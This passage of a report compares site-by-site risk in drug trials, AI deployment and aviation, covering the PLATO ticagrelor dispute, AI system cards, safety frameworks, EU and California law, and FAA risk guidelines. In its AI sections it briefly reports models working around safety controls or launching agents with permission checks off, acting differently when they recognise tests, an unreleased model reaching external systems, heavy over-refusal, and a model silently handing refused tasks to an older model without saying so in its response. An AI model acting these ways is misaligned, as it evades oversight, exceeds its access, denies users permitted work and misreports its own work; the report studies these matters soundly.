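| A | 20% | 16% | 0.8 |
| B | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |
| C | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |

Centre A's patients are sicker than B's, so more of them have heart attacks on either drug. Statisticians call this a *centre effect*. The new drug cuts the risk by a fifth at both centres but raises it at C. When a treatment's effect depends on the centre, this is called a *treatment-by-centre interaction*. An interaction is quantitative if only the size of the effect varies, and qualitative if the direction reverses, as it does at C. Measured in percentage points, the new drug cuts the risk twice as much at A as at B (4 points against 2), so on that scale even A and B show an interaction.

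A trial can separate centre effects from interactions because each centre has its own comparison group. E9 advises researchers to randomise patients within each centre, so that centre A's sicker patients are split about evenly between the two drugs.

The usual sample-size calculation assumes that the treatment effect is the same at every centre. Under E9, the main analysis can adjust for centre effects and leave out the treatment-by-centre interaction, because routinely including it makes the test of the average effect less efficient when the effect is the same everywhere. Sohzu, Omori and Yoshimura (2001) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Methods to Deal with the Treatment-by-Centre Interaction* that this approach broke with the older practice of testing for an interaction first.

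If the drug works on average and the centres have enough patients to compare, researchers should check whether the effect varies between centres. They can plot each centre's result or run a significance test for the interaction, though E9 warns that this test has low power. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting the average effect, and the effect is three times as large in one half of the patients as in the other. The interaction test has only about a 37% chance of detecting that difference, because the estimated difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the drug works equally well everywhere.

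When the effect varies between centres, E9 calls for "vigorous attempts" to explain why, from the patients' characteristics or the way each centre ran the trial. If researchers find no explanation and only the size of the effect varies, they should recalculate the average with different weights for the centres to check whether the conclusion holds. If the effect reverses direction at some centres, they may need further trials.

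E9 also advises against centres of very unequal size, because the choice of weights then matters more. Similarly, the fleet average and the equal-site average differ because they weight unequal sites differently.

### Why some regions look bad by chance

By convention, researchers accept at most a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real one. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the extra 1.28 raises the chance of exceeding it to 90%.

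If the trial is divided into ten equal regions, each region's standard error is √10, or 3.16, times as large as the whole trial's, so the same true effect is 3.24 / 3.16 = 1.03 standard errors from zero. Each region then has about a 17% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on its own and a 15% chance of making the drug look harmful.

| Equal regions | Chance that a given region proves the benefit | Chance that at least one region looks harmful |
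|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 81% |
| 20 | 11% | over 99% |

In all three rows, the drug works equally well everywhere. The trial would need ten times as many patients for each of ten regions to have a 90% chance of showing a benefit on its own.

### Choosing the regions in advance

The European Medicines Agency's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials E17* (2017) is the European text of the ICH guideline on trials in several regions. Researchers choose enough patients to measure the overall effect, then divide them between regions. E17 recommends a balance between proportional shares, which make recruitment faster, and equal shares, which make regions easier to compare. It advises against requiring a statistically significant result in every region, because the trial could become too large to run.

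Researchers can pool small regions if they justify this in the protocol, before they see any results. Canada and the United States often form one region because their medical practices are similar. Researchers can also pool groups of patients across borders, such as Hispanic people in North and South America. If they chose the groups after seeing the results, they could hide a difference by combining a region where the treatment did badly with one where it did well.

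Researchers next examine *consistency*, which E17 defines as a lack of clinically relevant differences between regions. They start with factors they already expected to matter, such as disease severity or the doses of other drugs. If those don't explain a difference, they look at other known risk factors, and then at data from outside the trial. An explanation is more credible if it makes biological sense and if other outcomes or trials show the same pattern. For small regions, E17 also allows partial pooling.

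E17 treats a region as a stand-in for other factors, many of them unknown. If a drug works best in severe disease and one country's patients are more severely ill, the drug will appear to work better there. Once researchers compare patients with equally severe disease, the difference between countries may disappear.

Japan has had more specific criteria since 2007, when its health ministry published *Basic Principles on Global Clinical Trials*. The document gives two ways to choose the number of Japanese patients, both of which assume that the drug works equally well everywhere. The first is to include enough patients that the effect observed in Japan has at least an 80% chance of being more than half the overall effect. The second is to include enough that there is at least an 80% chance that the results favour the drug in every region.

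For a trial with a 90% chance of success, the first criterion requires about 22% of patients to be Japanese. To derive this, let f be Japan's share of patients, and measure effects in standard errors of the overall effect. Japan's effect is expected to exceed half the overall effect by 1.62, with a standard error of √(1/f − 0.75). For an 80% chance that Japan's effect exceeds half the overall effect, 1.62 must be 0.84 times that standard error, which gives f = 0.22. Five regions with the same requirement would together need more than 100% of the patients, which is why E17 calls the approach impractical when many regions want it. The second criterion allows at most four equal regions, since the chance that all of them look favourable is 81% with four and 68% with five.

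### PLATO and the American patients

PLATO, a trial with 18,624 patients, is a well-known example of regional variation because ticagrelor seemed to work nearly everywhere except in one region. The trial compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in people who had just had a heart attack or unstable angina, a warning sign of one. Both drugs stop platelets from clumping, and the patients also took aspirin.

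*The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program* (Dobesh and Patel, 2017) reports that within 12 months, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates at which events occur in two groups over time, was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.92), meaning the event rate was 16% lower with ticagrelor.

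The trend was the opposite among the 1,814 North American patients. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Andreotti, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports an interaction p-value of 0.05, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if the drug worked equally well everywhere. In the United States alone, 11.9% of patients on ticagrelor had an event, compared with 9.5% on clopidogrel, but that difference wasn't statistically significant by itself (p = 0.15).

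One explanation is chance. *Impact of the reporting source on Platelet Inhibition and Treatment Outcomes (PLATO)* (Serebruany, Tanguay and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,413 US patients, and the percentages imply about 150 events. If the true hazard ratio in the US was 0.84, a group of this size would have roughly a 14% chance of favouring clopidogrel and a 0.7% chance of a result as bad as the US one. But PLATO had enough patients to fill 13 such groups. The chance that at least one of them would favour clopidogrel is 87%, and the chance that at least one would look as bad as the US is about 9%. Chance is therefore plausible, but 9% is low enough to make it worth looking for a cause.

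PLATO would have given a clearer answer with a larger share of US patients. *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups* (Vaduganathan, Harrington and colleagues, 2016) examined a trial of a related drug, cangrelor, in which 37% of the patients analysed were American, compared with 8% in PLATO. Cangrelor reduced the odds of the main outcome by 30% in the US and 15% elsewhere, but the result outside the US wasn't significant by itself. The interaction test found no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.26). For heart attacks alone, cangrelor seemed to help only in the US (interaction p = 0.03), but one such result could easily occur by chance when several outcomes are compared.

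The other explanation for PLATO's result is the dose of aspirin. More than half of the US patients (53.6%) typically took at least 300 mg a day, compared with 1.7% of patients elsewhere. Dobesh and Patel give these hazard ratios for ticagrelor against clopidogrel, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Daily aspirin | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| High dose (300 mg or more in the US) | 1.62 (0.99 to 2.64) | 1.23 (0.71 to 2.14) |
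| Low dose (100 mg or less in the US) | 0.73 (0.40 to 1.33) | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.87) |

With low-dose aspirin, ticagrelor looks about as good in the US as elsewhere. With high-dose aspirin, it looks worse than clopidogrel in both places, as expected if aspirin caused the regional difference. But the confidence intervals are wide. They imply that the high-dose and low-dose results differ by about 2.0 standard errors in the US and 1.6 in the rest of the world, so the confirmation from other countries is weak.

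Nobody randomised the aspirin dose, either. *Ticagrelor*, an article written during the trial, describes a plan to give every patient 75 to 100 mg, but Dobesh and Patel report that doctors chose the dose. Doctors who prescribe 300 mg may also treat their patients differently in other ways. Herron and Bates (2024), in *Review of the Ticagrelor Trials Evidence Base*, note that nobody has explained how aspirin would have this effect, and conclude that chance can't be ruled out.

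The FDA approved ticagrelor in July 2011, with a warning against maintenance doses of aspirin above 100 mg. Ticagrelor had done worse than the comparison drug among the trial's US patients, so the approval relied on results from other countries and on the aspirin limit. The limit was reasonable even if aspirin doesn't explain the US result, because long-term low-dose aspirin works about as well as higher doses and causes less bleeding.

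### The dispute over PLATO's data

Critics proposed a third explanation, that the difference came from how the trial was run. According to Showkathali and Natarajan (2012), in *Antiplatelet and Antithrombin Strategies in Acute Coronary Syndrome*, independent organisations monitored the North American centres, while the drug's manufacturer monitored some of the eastern European centres whose results favoured ticagrelor. The trial's investigators replied that ticagrelor still came out ahead when they excluded the largest countries with favourable results.

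Serebruany and colleagues later went to court under US freedom-of-information law to get the list of 938 deaths that the manufacturer had sent to the FDA. They grouped the deaths by who had monitored each site.

| Who monitored the site | Deaths on ticagrelor | Deaths on clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's sponsor | 339 | 468 |
| Independent contractors | 75 | 56 |

The critics call the contractors' result significant at the 1% level, but that seems too strong. If a death was equally likely on either drug, a gap of 19 or more among 131 deaths would occur about 12% of the time. A contrast as large as the one between the two rows would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times. But the critics already knew the US result when they chose this division, and nobody had randomly assigned sites to monitors.

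The contractors' sites raise a problem for the aspirin explanation, although the numbers there are also small. High aspirin doses were rare outside the US, yet in Russia and Georgia 41 patients died on ticagrelor and 26 on clopidogrel.

Serebruany and colleagues also compared the trial's records of 53 deaths with local records and report that some had the wrong date or cause, in ways that favoured ticagrelor. They could not check most of the other deaths. Their evidence justifies an independent review of the full records, but it doesn't establish that ticagrelor is worse than clopidogrel.

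Later studies have made the average itself less certain. PLATO had no Japanese patients, and PHILO, a trial of 801 people in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, was meant to check whether its results held there. *Clopidogrel Versus Prasugrel Versus Ticagrelor in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndrome* notes that PHILO was too small to detect a significant difference. The hazard ratio favoured clopidogrel in both PHILO (1.47) and a Korean trial of 800 patients (1.62). Neither result was significant, but their weighted average is about 1.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.2. The patients' lower body weight, which may have exposed them to more ticagrelor, is another possible cause that doctors could check in any country.

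Herron and Bates also cite studies of routine care in several countries, including the US, Canada and Sweden, where ticagrelor prevented about as many events as clopidogrel but caused more bleeding. Such studies can't fully adjust for differences between patients. Treatment has also changed since PLATO recruited patients from 2006 to 2008. Better stents (the tubes that hold arteries open) have lowered the risk of clots, so a stronger drug has less to prevent.

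### Borrowing PLATO's North American results

A new trial can use earlier results without fully pooling the data. In Bayesian statistics, researchers express what they know beforehand as a probability distribution, called the prior, and combine it with the new data to get an updated distribution, called the posterior.

TC4, a trial at one Canadian hospital, compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in 1,005 patients who had received stents or similar treatment. The hospital used one drug for two months and then switched to the other, with only the first choice made at random. For their main analysis, the researchers decided in advance to use PLATO's North American results as the prior. This prior used data from the patients most like their own and left out the other 90% of PLATO's patients.

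TC4 found no significant difference between ticagrelor and clopidogrel in major events over a year. This doesn't independently confirm PLATO's North American result, because TC4's analysis included that result in its prior. If the prior gave every earlier patient full weight, 1,814 of the 2,819 patients behind the estimate, or 64%, would have come from PLATO. Andreotti and colleagues list the prior among TC4's limitations, along with its small size and differences between the two groups of patients, and they consider ticagrelor's benefit in North America an open question.

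The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) sets out when such borrowing is acceptable. Companies should fix the prior in the protocol and explain why the earlier data are relevant and how strongly they will influence the result. They should also simulate what happens if the new data contradict the prior, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. Choosing the method of borrowing before seeing the earlier trial's results sometimes helps, but TC4's researchers couldn't do this because PLATO's results had been public since 2009.

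The trial can then succeed if the posterior probability of a benefit is high enough. A posterior probability of 98% leaves a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, but only if the prior accurately summarized the earlier evidence. The FDA also accepts borrowing information between regions of a single trial. In a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, researchers used partial pooling to estimate the effect in Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

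### What an AI developer can take from this

The FDA approved ticagrelor based on its average effect, with a limit on the aspirin dose taken alongside it. A developer could likewise approve a model based on its average safety and set a condition on its use. Suppose a model that recommends drug doses is safe on average but fails more often at sites where no pharmacist checks its answers. The developer could require the check everywhere instead of withdrawing the model from the sites with bad results. As with the aspirin limit, weak evidence for the condition may be enough if it is easy to meet and has other benefits.

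Knowing the cause of a difference is also more useful to operators than knowing where it occurred. A US hospital that already used low-dose aspirin could learn from the dose results that its patients might benefit from ticagrelor, while the US average would have suggested the opposite. An operator can likewise check whether its own instructions contain a line linked to failures, even if nobody has tested its site. Developers should decide in advance which groups of sites to compare and which causes to look for first, because someone who searches the results from 1,000 sites afterwards will always find a few that look bad and a feature they share.

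The biggest difference is that trials randomise patients and compare treatments, while a developer usually has no control group when it measures a model's failure rate at a site. If the model fails on 0.4% of uses at one hospital and 0.1% across the fleet, the hospital may simply have harder cases. In a trial, randomisation would tend to spread the harder cases across both groups.

A developer can create a control group by randomly sending some of a site's requests to an older version of the model. The developer would need about 23,500 uses of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.2%. A site with 10,000 uses a year would take nearly five years to supply those 47,000 uses, so the developer would have to combine results from many sites, as drug companies do.

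Even then, the comparison would show which version is safer, but not whether either is safe enough. In the three-centre example, the new drug cuts the risk by a fifth at both A and B. If the promise was that no more than 10% of patients at any centre would have a heart attack, the rate would be within that limit at B (8%) but above it at A (16%).

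## What do AI developers and AI laws promise, and to whom?

AI developers publish average failure rates and decide whether a model as a whole is safe enough to release. Neither the averages nor the release decision gives an operator an upper limit on the failure rate at its own site. European law deals more with individual sites, but mainly by giving operators duties, and the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

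### Failure rates in system cards

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is useful to operators because it reports on the same model in two settings. One is the developer interface with no system prompt, which is roughly what an operator has before writing any instructions. The other is claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, whose system prompt includes safety instructions.

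Anthropic sent each model requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. An answer that helped with the harm counted as a failure.

| Model | Failures through the interface, no system prompt | Failures on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
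| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1 failed 11 times as often without the system prompt as with it. It is the worst of the four models through the interface, but almost level with the best on claude.ai. An operator that chose it over Opus 5 because of the claude.ai results could end up with the less safe model if the operator's own instructions left out safety.

These percentages are shares of harmful requests, so to calculate a failure rate per use, an operator also needs to know what fraction of its requests are harmful. If one request in 10,000 at an accounting firm is harmful, a 5.33% failure rate means about five failures per million uses. If one request in 50 at a drug-counselling service is harmful, the same rate means failures in about 0.11% of uses, just over the limit in the running example.

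The counselling service's real rate could be quite different. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, so 5.33% may be too low for that topic. But Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use while giving too much practical detail. It also tested the models without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which should stop some of these answers.

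Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also tests the model's behavior as an agent without production safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any of the other models compared. An operator can't tell from these results how often the model would give harmful help with the safeguards on.

Fewer published rates come from real work. Anthropic monitors its internal use of its models, and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls or starting other agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). This rate is for one site. If other sites were like it, the 1,000-site fleet could have up to 1,000 such events a year. The rate per task could be much higher, because an agent may need many completions for one task.

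OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations comes closer to a fleet average, but it excluded business accounts and the developer interface. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated content-safety results as changes from the previous model, so an operator couldn't calculate even the average rate from them.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an operator can't tell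 whether to expect better or worse behaviour at its own site.

### Release decisions cover the whole model

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Most require that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a model with "High" capability. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

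In September 2026, OpenAI gave its model Astra the higher rating of "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating is the same whether a hospital uses Astra to draft letters or a security firm uses it to attack test networks.

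For some risks, it is right to consider the total across all sites. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the public cares about the total risk, and it matters little which site the weapon-maker used. But a limit on total risk requires a number, and the frameworks rarely include one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

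The criteria come from much older industries, so low scores partly reflect how young AI risk management is. The study also graded written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. But inexperience doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the acceptance of aggregate risk among the field's unsolved problems. A developer may judge the risk of each of 1,000 deployments acceptable without deciding whether their combined risk is acceptable.

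Google's Frontier Safety Framework does take scale into account, since it allows that a small or private deployment may pose less risk than a large public one. In the running example's notation, Google lets N, the total number of uses, affect its decision. This is sensible if the aim is to limit the fleet total, but a site's small size doesn't make its patients any safer.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments in safety cases for AI: the model lacks a dangerous capability, controls would prevent harm even if it had the capability, or the model is unlikely to attempt a harmful act. An operator can weaken the second argument by connecting the model to tools that the controls don't cover.

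Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much the same form. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, consists of eight main claims, many of them with a probability expressed in words. One supporting claim is that catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". This claim puts all customers' sites in one category.

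The system card for Fable 5.1 rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic lowered its confidence after incidents during cybersecurity tests. These ratings can't be added up over sites or compared with a limit, because they have no numbers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that it isn't clear what test score would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on that threshold, though, and thinks most such decisions are good.

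OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. Such a case would cover a model's training, before any operator has the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the account to research, internal use and external release. Its one precise promise is that OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anyone with access could test this by timing it. But the promise protects against events inside OpenAI, and the document gives no equivalent figure for how soon OpenAI would act if a hospital's model started giving bad advice.

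These rules may soon change. OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### California counts single incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A framework with vague commitments is therefore harder to violate than one with specific commitments.

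The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, *from a single incident*. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

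This excludes most of the harm a fleet can do. Suppose a fault in a dosing model kills one patient at each of 1,000 hospitals over a year. The total is 20 times the threshold, but each incident is far below it. A wrong dose would not normally fall under any of the three behaviours either, so even 60 deaths at one hospital might not count.

A shared failure is harder to classify. If one faulty update caused 1,000 deaths on the same morning, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 1,000. Insurers face the same question when they decide how many claims share a policy limit.

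In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its response to the California law and the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the document defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI could add a limit on total harm across incidents to the Preparedness Framework without waiting for the law to change.

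### European law divides the duties

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. It divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system and is usually what this report calls an operator.

| | Provider | Deployer |
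|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tests the system and states its accuracy in the instructions | Follows the instructions, and keeps the input data it controls relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained and competent people to do so |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Watches the system in use and warns the provider about risks |
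| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Informs the provider first, then the authorities |
| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

The stated accuracy is normally an average over the provider's tests, although the instructions must also cover particular groups of people where appropriate. A deployer can compare its own results with the stated figure. If the stated failure rate is 0.1%, a hospital would expect about 10 failures in 10,000 uses, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than 0.4%. But to count its failures, the hospital would have to review all 10,000 uses, using the provider's definition of failure.

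Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on monitoring after sale, requires providers to analyse data that deployers "may" provide, along with data from other sources, to check that the system still complies with the Act. Providers don't have to estimate a failure rate for each site or tell a hospital that its rate is twice the average. They could meet the duty with pooled data, much as device manufacturers can when they report trends to EU regulators.

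These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, operators in Europe mostly depend on their contracts and on older laws, such as those for medical devices.

An operator can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. A clinic that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool, for example, takes on the provider's duties, including testing and monitoring. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs. It is unclear how much a small clinic could get from a large AI developer in that negotiation.

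The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with *systemic risk*. A systemic risk comes from the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or potential for harm, and can spread at scale from one product to others. As one test of reach, the Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which comes close to counting sites. Under these definitions, many small harms at many sites could add up to a systemic risk, but California's definition excludes such cumulative harm.

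The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, set measurable risk tiers and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They also agree to report on each model to the EU's AI Office, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. The transparency chapter requires them to describe the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Neither chapter requires a failure rate for each company's site, but the safety chapter does require the kind of explicit risk threshold that Stelling and colleagues found missing.

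### What contracts leave to the operator

Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit their purposes, including whether a person should review them. Its usage policy, as revised in September 2025, requires consumer services in areas such as law, health care and finance to have a qualified professional review advice before it reaches the person it affects, and to disclose their use of AI. Business customers serving minors must follow additional safeguards, according to the Fable 5.1 system card.

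Professional review catches individual mistakes and could also measure how common they are. If an operator's reviewers found no serious error in 2,995 independent answers, the operator would have its own evidence for a 0.1% limit on the rate of serious errors. But the review rule doesn't require operators to count errors, so most of this evidence is probably lost.

Operators have their own traffic but not the developer's test prompts, its graders or other sites' failure rates. The developer may see more of that traffic than the operator analyses. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that customers had to let Anthropic keep their Fable data for 30 days. OpenAI told the OECD that it gives users "moderation tools and transparency reports" (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). A moderation tool can help an operator screen its own outputs for certain kinds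 of content, but the operator can learn little about its own site from a report on the whole service.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes that the law require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. That works well for passwords and servers, but it is less clear who controls a failure that occurs only when one operator's instructions are combined with one version of the model. The developer can't see the problem in its standard tests, and the operator can't inspect the model.

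Anthropic makes some access decisions customer by customer. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). The programme vets who the customer is and what it wants to do, which is different from measuring how often the model fails for that customer.

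### Why developers don't publish rates for each site

One reason is that developers don't know what operators will do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, its instructions, and the tools and other systems connected to it, and that methods for predicting misuse are still immature. A developer can't test a model on instructions that nobody has written yet. This excuses a developer for not having a site's failure rate at launch, but less so after a year of use.

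Privacy can also make it harder to count failures at each site. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers' search for the routing fault in 2025, and a hospital may not want anyone at an AI company reading its patients' questions. But for the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had a model grade samples of real cybersecurity traffic and combined the results in a way that it says preserves users' privacy. It could count failures at each site in a similar way if the operator agreed.

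The strongest objection is probably the labor required. At two minutes a case, checking 2,995 cases for each of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers would take nearly 600 people a year. Automatic grading would greatly reduce that work. Suppose a site has 10,000 uses and 10 real failures, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 50 good answers by mistake. An expert could check the 60 flagged cases in two hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 333 hours. Someone would still have to sample the unflagged cases, because a grader that misses failures makes a site look safer than it is.

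When operators complain, it is often about not knowing what they are getting. Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects through the interface, but those tests left out the production safeguards. The testing company Vals AI reported that with the safeguards on, the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. These safeguards could make the model almost useless to a biology company, while a law firm might never notice them. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic reports that its cybersecurity safeguards block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

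Refusals can also change which model does the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and handed them over to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response. An operator who ran similar tasks and never read the log would count both models' failures as Fable 5's.

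## Whose risk should the guarantee limit?

A guarantee should limit both the total harm across the fleet and the risk at the worst known site. US aviation already works this way. When a fault turns up in airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how many people the fault could kill in total and how dangerous it makes an hour of flight.

### Two measures for one fault

The method is in the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a 2025 draft that revises a 2011 version. Engineers apply it to one fault at a time, in aircraft already in service. *Fleet risk* is the number of deaths they expect over the remaining life of the affected aircraft if the FAA orders no fix:

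fleet risk = expected occurrences of the fault × chance that one causes an accident × deaths per accident

*Individual risk* is the chance that the fault kills a given person on board in one hour of flight:

individual risk = occurrences per flight hour × chance that one causes an accident × share of those on board who die

Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident that kills half of the 160 people on board. If the affected aircraft together have 10 million hours left to fly, engineers would expect 100 failures, 0.1 accidents and 8 deaths. The individual risk of death is 5 in a billion per flight hour, however many aircraft there are.

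For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA counts *weighted events* instead of deaths. Each accident counts as the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 whether the aircraft carries ten people or 140. For ten-seat jets, a limit of three deaths would allow 0.3 such crashes, while the weighted limit allows 0.02.

| Measure | Guideline in the 2025 draft | What happens above it |
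|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk, 150 or more on board | 3 deaths | The fault may need a mandatory fix |
| Fleet risk, fewer than 150 on board | 0.02 weighted events | The fault may need a mandatory fix |
| Individual risk | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The fault may need a mandatory fix |
| Individual risk until the fix | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | The FAA considers urgent action and airlines should minimise passenger flights |
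| Individual risk until the fix | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | The aircraft should not carry airline passengers at all |

The individual guideline is fairly loose. The 2011 guidance put a US airline passenger's average risk of death at around 1 in 100 million per flight hour, according to *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by the US National Academies. A single fault can add about ten times that risk before it reaches the guideline.

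The FAA adds up fleet risk across groups of aircraft, but it doesn't average individual risk. If one group is more dangerous because of how or where it flies, the FAA uses that group's risk as the individual risk for the whole analysis. An AI developer following this rule would report the failure rate at its worst known site alongside the fleet total.

The group has to be real, however. The FAA tells engineers not to calculate a worst case just because it is theoretically possible. If the danger comes from several conditions together, engineers count the combination only if they expect it on at least ten future flights. Suppose one condition affects 1 flight in 1,000 and another, independently, affects 1 in 10,000. In a fleet with 20 million flights left, the two conditions would occur together on about two flights, so engineers would ignore the combination. With 200 million flights left,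 they would expect it on about 20 flights and have to count it.

These values are guidance, and the FAA can act when the risk is below them or decline to act when it is above them. Its draft policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, describes the method as one of several factors in a decision. The FAA published both drafts for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a trade association for aircraft parts makers. As of September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no open drafts, so the comment period has closed, but the FAA may not have issued a final version.

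The draft would tighten the rule for large aircraft. The 2011 handbook used 0.02 weighted events for passenger aircraft of every size, which comes to six deaths for an aircraft with 300 people on board, and the draft would lower that to three.

### When the two measures disagree

The next table compares two fleets of aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board and a fault whose accidents kill everyone.

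| | Two aircraft | A very large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours left, in total | 18,000 | 300 million |
| Accidents from the fault | 1 per million hours | 1 per billion hours |
| Fleet risk (guideline 0.02) | 0.018, passes | 0.3, fails |
| Individual risk (guideline 1 in 10 million) | 1 in 1 million, fails | 1 in 1 billion, passes |

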